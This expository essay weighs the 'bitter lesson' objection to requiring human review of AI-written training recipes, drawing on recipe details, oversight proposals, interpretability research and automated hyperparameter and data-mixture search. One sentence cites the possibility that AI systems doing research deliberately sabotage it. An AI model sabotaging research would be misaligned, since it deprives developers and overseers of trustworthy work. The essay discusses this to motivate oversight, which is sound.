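# The bitter-lesson objection to human-designed AI training recipes

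## The bitter lesson and the proposal that humans review AI-written training recipes

AI companies now use AI systems to design and run many of the experiments that lead to the next AI system, and some researchers want humans to approve the results before anyone builds on them. A strict version of this safeguard would require that humans be able to read and understand a training recipe before a developer uses it to train the next model. A training recipe is everything that determines how a model learns, including its data and their proportions, its architecture, its objectives and the order of the training stages. The bitter-lesson objection to this rule is named after Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on the history of AI. The argument is that methods computers find by trial or by learning have repeatedly beaten methods people worked out from their own understanding,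 so limiting recipes to those people can understand would discard much of what AI-driven research has to offer.

### What a training recipe contains

Developers rarely publish their training recipes in full, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the full recipes for six language models. The largest, which makes a convenient example, has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

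Training starts from text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The team drew on web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of this material were machine-generated. Someone has to decide the data mixture, which is the share of each source. The team chose a mixture heavy in web text after predicting the benchmark scores that different mixtures would give at full scale.

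The architecture is the layout of the network. Most of this model's 61 layers contain 192 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's prediction errors into changes to its parameters. The team used AdamW, a standard choice, and had to pick its hyperparameters, the settings that someone must choose before training starts. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the parameters. The batch size, here about 34 million tokens, is the amount of text the model processes between changes. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero at each step.

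In pre-training, which takes most of the computation, the model learns to predict the next token. Mid-training has the same objective but uses more carefully curated data and much longer passages.

| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Passage length (tokens) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | 7.05 | 8k | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pre-training, phase 2, with a new data mixture | 8.05 | 8k | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
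| Mid-training, stage 1 | 1.09 | 32k | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, falling to a tenth of that |
| Mid-training, stage 2 | 0.50 | 128k | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training, stage 3 | 0.12 | 512k | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training, stage 4 | 0.20 | 512k | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Post-training turns the result into an assistant. The team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following. Each version acted in an environment, such as a sandboxed computer or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the training algorithm made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions into one model, which took a few minutes. Finally, they looked for remaining weaknesses and trained the merged model on demonstrations aimed at them.

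The numbers in such a recipe come partly from earlier models and partly from small experiments. The batch size began as a near copy of the one in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a similar training budget. The K2 Team tested a scaled-down version of it in proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for a run too expensive to repeat. The team used three small models and tried nine learning rates for each model and batch size. Halving the batch size lowered the final training loss (the error on the training text) by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. On held-out text, the loss fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 percent for two of the models and rose by 0.1 percent for the third. Based on these results, the team halved the batch size for the big run. For the learning rate, it fitted a rule to small experiments, η ∝ 1/√N, where η is the best learning rate and N is the number of parameters used for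 each token. Under this rule, quadrupling N halves the learning rate.

This recipe is already partly hand-structured, because people chose some of it, such as the five domains of post-training, from their understanding of the problem. It is also partly searched, because the team tried many candidates and kept those that scored best. A component can also be learned, which means that an optimization procedure fits it to data. An example would be a small neural network that scores web pages to select pages for the training set.

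The optimizer settings for all six models fit in two tables, which a qualified person could study in an afternoon. The training data take up 21.6 terabytes and the code fills 17 repositories. Nobody could read all of that, even though a human team is responsible for it, so a rule that required reviewers to read everything would already exclude today's recipes.

### Who wants humans to approve, and what they ask for

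Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems improving themselves and building their successors. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explained the basic worry in an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He said the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. AI-written training recipes raise a narrower worry. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that a flaw in AI-written research can pass into the resulting model. The developer may never notice the flaw, and removing it means training the model again. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds the possibility that the AI systems doing the research deliberately sabotage it.

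In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety made an early demand for human approval. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* draws a red line against AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers an AI-written recipe for a successor. But the statement does not specify what the human must have read or understood before approving, so a manager who signs off on an unread recipe would arguably satisfy the wording.

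Two years later, a more elaborate scheme appeared in China. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), a commentary republished from the Economic Observer, sorts AI research systems into five tiers. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra limits. Systems that optimize towards a fixed goal would run in isolation and keep logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses and modify structures would face resource limits and compulsory outside testing, and those that carry out most of the research process would need a special licence and continuous audits. Full recursive self-improvement without supervision would be forbidden in principle. The scheme also has four gates, on capabilities, resources, evaluation and deployment. The evaluation gate separates the steps of the loop so that no single system both proposes and judges its own improvements. Humans must approve all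 major changes at the deployment gate, but the developer may already have trained the model by then, whereas a review rule would require approval earlier. The commentary's summary of the scheme also does not require that a human be able to read the recipe.

Two other proposals come closer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* asks developers to understand thoroughly how their systems are trained, even once AI has automated the work, but concedes that nobody has settled what would make human approval meaningful. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. Under their scheme, independent auditors would select pieces of research, explicitly including changes to a training recipe, and question the people responsible. Those people would have to explain the design, implementation and rationale without help from AI. If they failed, the company would have to pause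 the release of every system that depends on that work. The auditors would check only a sample of the research. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Most recipes would therefore go unaudited. The staff would also not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since researchers mostly cannot explain this.

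The gap between approving AI work and understanding it already exists in practice. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes an AI system built with heavy use of AI agents, reports that humans made the final choice in 85.5 percent of decisions about methods and parameters. Over four weeks, however, the median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5, and the paper acknowledges that each decision came to depend on more agent work than one person can inspect closely. The project would probably pass the Beijing test even as it moved away from the understanding that a review rule is meant to secure.

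None of these proposals is the review rule in its strict form, and in 2026 the field is far from agreeing on any rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* started from the observation that people broadly agree a new kind of oversight is needed but not on what form it should take. Some grounds for opposing such a rule are unrelated to the bitter lesson. Hyperdimensional's AI policy essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* notes that no explainability requirement exists for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and opposes introducing one for now because its author doubts that policymakers could design it well. The bitter-lesson objection would apply even to a perfectly drafted rule.

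### Sutton's essay

Sutton argues that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as though they will always have the amount of computation they have today, and with a fixed amount, the obvious way to improve a system is to put more human knowledge into it. But over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project, more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

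Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" draws its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About twenty years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once used methods that looked for edges and generalized cylinders, but have since replaced those methods with deep neural networks.

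Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to the researchers. In the long run, the benefit levels off and the approach even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through Sutton's two general methods, search and learning. A chess program searches when it examines possible lines of play and keeps the best, and a Go program learns when it plays against itself and uses the results to adjust how it evaluates positions.

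Sutton ends the essay by advising researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, because these are endlessly complex. Instead, they should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Under this advice, people still build the meta-methods. Sutton does not discuss whether humans should review what AI systems produce, so both sides of the dispute over a review rule would need further argument to use the essay as support.

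### Does the lesson reach training recipes?

A training recipe looks very much like a meta-method. Next-token prediction with AdamW is a procedure for finding things like grammar, a theory of objects and chess in data, and it has none of them built in. Sutton recommends that people supply procedures of this kind. On a literal reading, then, a human-written recipe follows the bitter lesson, and the essay gives no reason to have machines write recipes instead.

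The bitter lesson may still apply to recipes, for two reasons. First, recipes contain a fair amount of human judgement about content, including which sources to favour, which passages count as well curated, and which five skills get their own round of reinforcement learning. Second, Sutton's economic explanation applies at whatever level people put their knowledge in. If someone can score recipes automatically, a search over recipes also gets better as computation gets cheaper, while a researcher's intuition about batch sizes does not.

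*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which appeared a few weeks after Sutton's essay and cited it, made this step explicit. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, described a progression in machine learning. Researchers first program a whole system by hand, then design some parts and let the machine learn how to combine them, and finally let it learn everything. In vision, researchers used hand-designed feature detectors in the middle period, and from about 2012 networks learned the features themselves. Clune expected the same to happen to "the machinery of machine learning itself". He cited the growing use of automatically tuned hyperparameters and automated architecture search, which had already produced record results on the heavily studied image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR and ImageNet.

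Clune proposed a program with three parts: learning the architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and automatically generating the training environments and data. Together they cover most of a training recipe. He called the result an AI-generating algorithm and contrasted it with the "manual" approach, in which people discover the building blocks one by one and then have the enormous job of fitting them together. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his approach was more likely to reach general AI first, but he expected the manual approach to produce better-performing systems in the near to middle term.

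Seven years later, the K2 recipe supports only part of this. The team searched for its learning rates and batch size. But it took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, a Chinese model family, and justified a new component of the attention mechanism partly by theoretical argument. The optimizer was also designed by people. One university team's recipe is weak evidence about companies that keep theirs secret, but it suggests that learned architectures and optimizers had not become dominant by 2026. Clune has meanwhile co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving AI. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

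Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, has doubts about the bitter lesson even in chess, one of its standard examples. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined roughly 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen counts it as a hybrid and guesses that a pure self-learning system would have lost to it in 1997. He also complains that the word "ultimately" in the lesson could mean five years or a hundred. He treats the lesson as a useful heuristic and urges people to look at the evidence case by case.

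The time scale matters a great deal for recipes, because a developer who trains a model next spring wants to know what works by then. The compute each trial takes matters too. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second, whereas testing a recipe means training a model, and even with proxy runs a developer can try only a tiny fraction of that number. But Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Knowledge of what makes a good recipe is often weak in this way. For example, the K2 Team first guessed a batch size twice as large as the one it ended up using, even though its guess followed a leading laboratory's choice at nearly the same budget.

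### The objection as an argument

With Clune's extension in place, the objection has this form:

1. In training recipes, learned and searched components beat hand-structured ones.
2. The gains from AI-driven research come largely from such components.
3. A review rule excludes those components or blunts them.
4. Therefore the rule forfeits those gains.

Clune is the main source for premise 1, and Sutton supplies the historical pattern behind it. Neither of them argues for the whole.

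Premise 2 is about what AI systems do when they improve a recipe, and it needs its own evidence. Someone could accept everything in Clune's paper and still find that AI systems mostly work as human researchers do, only faster, by reading the code, forming a hypothesis and changing a few lines. Schlak reports that AI has improved snippets of code that control how quickly a model trains. These improvements are gains from AI-driven research, but a person may well be able to read the resulting code. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June 2026 that humans still decided which part of the code the AI should improve.

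The closest statement to premise 3 in this literature is Clune's remark that an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand. But he was describing the finished machine, and a review rule covers the training recipe. Today's language models are opaque in Clune's sense even when people wrote all of their training code. Whether the rule would exclude a component found by search depends on the component's form, which can be as simple as a single number. Bodkin and colleagues quote a different worry from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. This supports the weaker half of the premise, because a queue of readable recipes causes delays that a developer can reduce by adding reviewers, but more reviewers will not make an unreadable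 recipe readable.

These qualifications also apply to the conclusion. If the rule only makes some components less effective, it loses only part of the gains, and the size of that loss would have to be measured. Even if the full conclusion holds, a government or a company might decide that the safety is worth the lost gains.

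## How a recipe was found and whether a human can review it

The objection's third premise, that a review rule excludes or weakens learned and searched components, confuses a component's origin with its form. The origin is whether the component was structured by hand, found by search, or learned. The form can be a few numbers, a formula, a program, a neural network, or a list of billions of separate decisions. A reviewer has to read the form, which the origin only weakly predicts.

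### Origin and form come apart

A model found by search can be easier for a human to review than one designed by experts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares two models that predict whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts, which has more than 130 factors and a secret formula. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is opaque largely because it is secret, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. Access would solve that problem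 for someone reviewing a training recipe, but it would not help with a component that is too complicated to follow.

The optimizer Lion is a purer case, and it belongs to training recipes. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, ran a search over small programs, starting from copies of the standard optimizer AdamW. The search repeatedly copied a good program, inserted, deleted or altered one statement at random, and tested the result on a training task that took less than 20 minutes on one chip. Each experiment generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. These were messy. By the end of a search, about 70 percent of the statements in a program had no effect on its output, and software stripped them out. The researchers then tidied the best program by hand. They removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote, and an arcsine that made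 no difference to quality. This left the following rule:

u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is a parameter of the model, and g is its gradient, which measures how the error changes as w increases. The momentum m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay. The constants β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.99 by default. Because the sign function keeps only the direction of the change, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, apart from weight decay. A qualified person can read the whole rule in a few minutes.

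Lion came partly from search and partly from human design. People wrote the starting program, picked the 45 mathematical functions the search could use, and cleaned up the result. When Chen and colleagues tried two million programs at random instead, even the best was much worse than AdamW.

They also chose in advance to search over programs rather than train a neural network to act as the optimizer, partly because people can analyse and understand programs more easily. *OPTScientist* (2026) restricts the form further. It searches for optimizers in a special programming language with fixed types of data and operations, since unrestricted code search often produces programs that are invalid or hard to audit. But a very narrow language yields only variants of methods people already know.

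### Three grades of reviewability

"Reviewable" can mean at least three things. A component is *readable* if a qualified person can read it in full and say what it does. It is *explained* if someone also knows why it works. It is *foreseeable* if someone can predict how it will affect the trained model. Four hypothetical components show how these differ.

| Component | Origin | Form | Readable? | Explained? | Foreseeable? |
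|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty data mixture weights | Searched | Twenty numbers | Yes | Barely | Roughly |
| Ten-line update rule | Searched | Short program | Yes | Perhaps years later | In part |
| Scorer for ten billion documents | Learned | Neural network, plus its ten billion decisions | No | In outline | Hardly |
| 300,000-line data pipeline | Hand-structured | Very long program | Only in pieces | In pieces, if the programmers remember | Hardly |

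Suppose the search over mixture weights settles on 11.3 percent computer code. A reviewer can see the number and guess that the model will program better than one trained on 5 percent. But the only reason anyone can give for choosing 11.3 percent over 10 is that it scored better in proxy runs.

Google was already using the Lion update rule in 2023, in a system that predicts clicks on search adverts. Theorists did not fully understand why it worked until later, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025). Work from 2024 showed that Lion in effect minimizes the loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ. Even with this explanation, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted Lion's effects from its formula. In a large language-modelling experiment, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity, a measure of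 prediction error, between Lion and an older optimizer, yet the models trained with Lion did better on average at tasks where they saw one worked example.

A human cannot even read the document scorer. Its individual weights mean nothing to a reader, and reviewing its decisions at one per second, day and night, would take more than 300 years. A reviewer could check a sample of the decisions or look at the network's training data, but neither is the same as reading the scorer itself.

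The pipeline complicates the objection because people wrote all of it, yet it is harder to review than either of the components found by search. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 1,000 hours to read its 300,000 lines, or about six months of full-time work, and the developer would probably have changed the code by then. Each line makes sense on its own, but problems arise from how the parts interact, for example when one team's filter discards what another team's filter was meant to keep.

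Few recipes are foreseeable, whoever wrote them. Requiring foresight would therefore stop human-led training too, for reasons unrelated to the bitter lesson. A rule requiring an explanation would have kept Lion out of use until theorists could explain why it worked. The review rule's phrase "read and understand" clearly requires readability and arguably requires some explanation too.

How a recipe was found still affects whether a reviewer can learn the reasons for it. A reviewer can ask the pipeline's programmers why they drop short pages, and may get a reason that someone can check. If an automated search chose the rule, often the only available reason is that it scored well. An AI research agent can write a rationale for its choice, but the reviewer then has to decide whether to believe it.

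### Repairing the third premise

The phrase "those components" in the third premise is ambiguous. It refers back to the first premise, which groups components by how they were found, but a rule about what humans can read has to group them by form. The step works only if everything learned or searched is unreadable, and the mixture weights and Lion are readable counterexamples.

A narrower version of the premise survives:

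> Some of the best components have no short readable form.

"Best" has to mean better than anything readable, not just better than what people have designed by hand. If a neural network selects training documents better than a filter that engineers wrote, that supports the first premise. It does not yet support the repaired third premise, because a search might find a short, readable filter that does as well as the network. The performance lost under the review rule is the gap between the network and the best readable filter, whether a person or a search found that filter.

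The claim covers only "some" cases, which limits the loss. If only document selection lacks a good readable form, the rule still allows the gains from better optimizers and mixtures. "Have no short readable form" could mean that no short equivalent exists or that one exists but nobody has found it. A developer who needs a recipe next month loses the same amount either way, but in the second case more search could recover the loss.

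### Why some components may resist reading

Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" partly supports the repaired premise. A network that judges documents must encode information about chemistry, sarcasm, spam and French grammar. If Sutton is right, no page of rules will match the network's performance. But an optimizer is a meta-method, which can be short even when it finds something too complex to write on a page.

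Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that very powerful general predictors have to be complex, even with unlimited data and computation. He studied programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next one, and he measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. For any predictor, someone can construct a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite bit. The program that does this is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n. Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem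 limits what mathematics can establish about prediction algorithms past a moderate level of complexity, which makes them harder to explain.

It is unclear how much this matters for training recipes. The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, which nobody needs from a language model. Legg also proved that very simple predictors can learn some sequences of any complexity. A program that always predicts 0, for example, will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in unbroken zeros, however irregular the beginning. The limit is also high, because twenty pages of code can hold several hundred thousand bits, and the theorem only implies that such a program cannot learn every sequence above roughly that complexity. Readable learning methods must have some limit, but the theorem gives no reason to think that today's recipes are near it.

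### The argument from many near-equal models

The main theoretical argument on the other side comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman claimed that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. He had also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this effect to dispute his claim, arguing that if there are many near-equal models, at least one is likely to be simple.

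*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, used to predict who will default on a loan. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2 percent of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, reached 73.1 percent, and a decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72 percent. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining opaque models, whose organizers had assumed that no interpretable model would be accurate enough.

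Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the argument precise. They define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a class F whose error L on the training data is within a tolerance θ of the error of the best model, f̂:

R(θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

An idealized example shows why the size of this set matters. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 models are good, and that a random 526 of the 100,000 are simple. The chance that at least one simple model is good is then above 99 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the models were good, about 5,200 would have to be simple to give the same chance.

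Simple models are not actually a random sample, so the paper's more realistic theorem relies on other conditions. The Rashomon set must be large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. The loss must also change smoothly, so that models close to each other have similar errors. Under these conditions, each neighbourhood contains a simple model that is also accurate. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest checking indirectly by running several different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may well be large.

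Noise in the outcomes is one cause of a large Rashomon set. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on luck, so a complex model fits accidents in the training data and does badly on new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how analysts respond by moving to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models comes close to the best. But Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcomes without noise.

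### From credit scores to training recipes

The evidence for this argument comes mostly from tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of missed payments, means something by itself. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, deny that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general, but say that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text. They also use a different standard of interpretability for such data. One of Rudin's examples is a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head or throat with those of birds in the training images. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was based on, but it is still a neural network that nobody could read in full.

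The argument seems to work for some parts of a recipe. Lion's search produced a program containing an arcsine. The researchers made a version without the arcsine, found that it performed equally well, and kept this more readable version. In some searches, they also saw a form of overfitting, where programs kept improving on the small test tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. This overfitting gives developers a reason to prefer simple update rules even if nobody reviews them.

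Document selection looks much less promising. The input is raw text, and the theorem would require a short set of rules close to every good neural scorer, which seems unlikely for the reasons Sutton gives. Rudin puts language among the problems without noise, where extremely complex networks dominate. That label is debatable for next-token prediction, since a sentence can often continue in several ways. But if language is noisy, the argument is even weaker, because the noise has not been enough to produce a small model that competes with the large ones.

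The tolerance θ also matters, because a stricter tolerance makes the Rashomon set smaller and so less likely to contain anything readable. In the FICO comparison, accuracy typically varied by two or three percentage points from one test sample to another, so smaller gaps between models meant little. Developers of language models need a stricter tolerance because they act on much smaller differences. The K2 Team, for example, halved its batch size after trials in which the loss on held-out text improved by about 1 percent at most.

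Even when a readable equivalent exists, someone has to find it. CORELS found its three rules, and proved them optimal for its objective, in under a minute, because checking a rule against a table of defendants takes very little computation, whereas checking a recipe takes a training run. Rudin and colleagues also warn that approximating an already chosen model usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, since that model is a fixed, noiseless function. A developer who trains an opaque document scorer and then asks for a readable copy should therefore expect to lose some accuracy. Developers have a better chance of avoiding that loss if they search for a readable scorer from the start and judge it by the models it produces.

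Readability may also improve performance. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, but interpreting the results helped her team correct problems in the data, which improved performance much more. Researchers who can read a recipe might catch mistakes in the same way. This benefit depends on humans doing the troubleshooting, so it will shrink as AI systems take over that work.

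A reviewer also learns less from a readable training recipe than from a readable credit model. Anyone who reads the decision tree for loans can work out its answer for any borrower, but even a fully readable recipe produces an opaque network.

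## Automated search over hyperparameters and data mixtures

The objection's first premise, that learned and searched components beat hand-structured ones, should hold most clearly when the component is a short list of numbers. Proxy runs can score any such list, and few people have a firm intuition about whether code should make up 30 or 35 percent of the training text. The evidence mostly favours search, but the margin depends on how good the hand-chosen list was, and in one careful comparison a one-sentence rule beat both the hand-made list and the learned ones.

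### Grid, random and Bayesian search

In a grid search, someone lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the computer tries every combination. The K2 Team ran a small grid search when it tried nine learning rates for each model and batch size. The method becomes impractical as the number of hyperparameters grows, because trying five values for each of six hyperparameters takes 5⁶ = 15,625 training runs.

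Random search draws each trial at random from the allowed ranges. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued in 2012 that this usually beats a grid, because a few hyperparameters tend to matter much more than the rest. Suppose only the learning rate matters and a developer has enough compute for nine runs. A three-by-three grid over learning rate and weight decay tries three learning rates, while nine random draws try nine. Random search also scales well to many hyperparameters. If 5 percent of all settings are good, the chance that 60 random trials all miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, however many hyperparameters there are.

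Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, apply it to data mixtures, but the procedure is the same for a learning rate. They fit a Gaussian process to the completed training runs. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty for every untried setting. It assumes that similar settings produce similar scores, so the uncertainty is small near completed runs and large far away from them. The computer then works out the expected improvement of each candidate:

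EI = E[max(0, y − y*)]

Here y is the candidate's unknown score, y* is the best score so far, and E is the average over the scores the Gaussian process predicts, weighted by their probability. Suppose y* is 70. A candidate with a predicted score of 70.5 and almost no uncertainty has an expected improvement of 0.5. A candidate with a predicted score of 69 and a standard deviation of 4 has one of about 1.1, because it might score well above 70, and a bad result wastes only one trial. The computer therefore tries the uncertain candidate, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats. The method suits problems with up to about 20 inputs and up to about 1,000 trials. People still decide which hyperparameters to vary, over what ranges, and which score to improve.

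### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers run these searches on small models, but the best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. The usual remedy is to measure how the best setting changes with size and extend the trend. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete example. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, trained small models of four sizes, using between 0.3 and 2.2 billion parameters for each token. It tried six learning rates and five training lengths, from 30 to 480 billion tokens. For each size and length, it fitted a parabola to the final losses and took the lowest point as the best learning rate. It then fitted one formula to all of these best rates:

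η = 10^4.488 × N^(−0.4639) × D^(−0.2661)

N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Laguna XS.2, the smaller of Poolside's two models, uses 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Its batches were three times as large as those in the trials. Poolside normally corrects for this by multiplying by √3, which gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. The company used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to leave a safety margin.

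The exponent on N is close to the −1/2 in the K2 Team's rule, even though the two teams used different optimizers. That agreement is reassuring, because Poolside had to extend its formula to a training run more than 60 times longer than any in the trials. The run was stable, but a single run cannot show whether another learning rate would have done better. People chose the form of the equation and the safety margin, while the search supplied three constants.

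Direct comparisons between automated tuning and an expert are easier to find for small networks. In 2012 Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used Bayesian optimization on an image-recognition network that an expert had already tuned by hand, and cut its error rate from about 18 percent to about 15. A fair comparison for a large language model would need a second full-size run with the expert's settings, and few developers would pay for one. The K2 Team's small trials are a weak substitute, and they improved only slightly on the batch size borrowed from DeepSeek.

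### Why a good guess loses so little

A data mixture is also a list of numbers, with the extra condition that the numbers add up to one. Suppose a developer trains three small models on text that contains 10, 30 and 50 percent code, and that their losses are 3.10, 3.00 and 3.06. Exactly one parabola passes through these points:

L(x) = 2.99875 + 2(x − 0.325)²

Loss is lowest at a code share x of 0.325. An expert who guessed 0.3 without running any trials would get a loss only 0.00125 above the minimum, whereas one who guessed 0.1 would get a loss about 0.10 above it. The second guess is nine times as far from the best share, and because the excess loss grows with the square of the distance, it is 81 times as large.

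A loss difference of 0.00125 is too small to detect. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their training runs, changing only the random seed, and the validation loss moved by as much as 0.0085. In the example, every code share from 0.26 to 0.39 is within 0.0085 of the minimum. Search can therefore look very valuable or nearly worthless, because any reported gain over a hand-chosen mixture depends partly on how good that mixture was.

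Good guesses get harder with more sources. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, borrow a formula that statisticians use for recipes and chemical blends:

L = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The first sum adds a contribution from each source i, proportional to its share xᵢ. The second adds a term for every pair of sources, and a negative βᵢⱼ means that the two lower the loss more together than their separate contributions suggest. With only two sources, code and everything else, the formula is a parabola. In the example above, the loss is 3.91 for pure code and 3.21 for no code, and the pair coefficient of −2 makes some blends better than either.

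With 17 sources, the formula has 153 terms. When Mao and Du fitted it to data from real experiments, several sources that looked weak on their own became useful in combination with others, especially web text. Someone who adjusts one source's share at a time would easily miss this.

### How the automated methods work

DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, became a standard point of comparison for later methods. It starts by training a small reference model on an initial mixture. It then trains another small model while adjusting the shares αᵢ of the sources, in order to solve

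min over θ, max over α of Σ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)]

Here θ is the new model's parameters, Lᵢ(θ) is its loss on source i, and Lᵢ(ref) is the reference model's loss on that source. The maximization shifts the mixture towards sources where the new model is furthest behind the reference model, and the minimization trains the new model on them. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict, so a high loss on it does not mean more training would help. The final mixture is the average of the shares over the run.

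The original DoReMi experiments used a model with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for one with 8 billion. The larger model needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the accuracy of a model trained on the dataset's default mixture. This ratio is a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new method's result. It excludes the computation used in the search. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 760 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for a single round of DoReMi's small-scale training, and a developer needs several rounds.

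RegMix turns the problem into a regression. Its main experiment, which Mao and Du reanalysed, used 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The researchers drew 512 mixtures at random and trained a tiny model, with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens of each. They fitted a regression to predict the loss from each source's share of the mixture, used it to score many simulated mixtures, and chose the best. The method needs only the ranking of mixtures to carry over from tiny models to large ones, so the tiny models don't have to predict a large model's loss.

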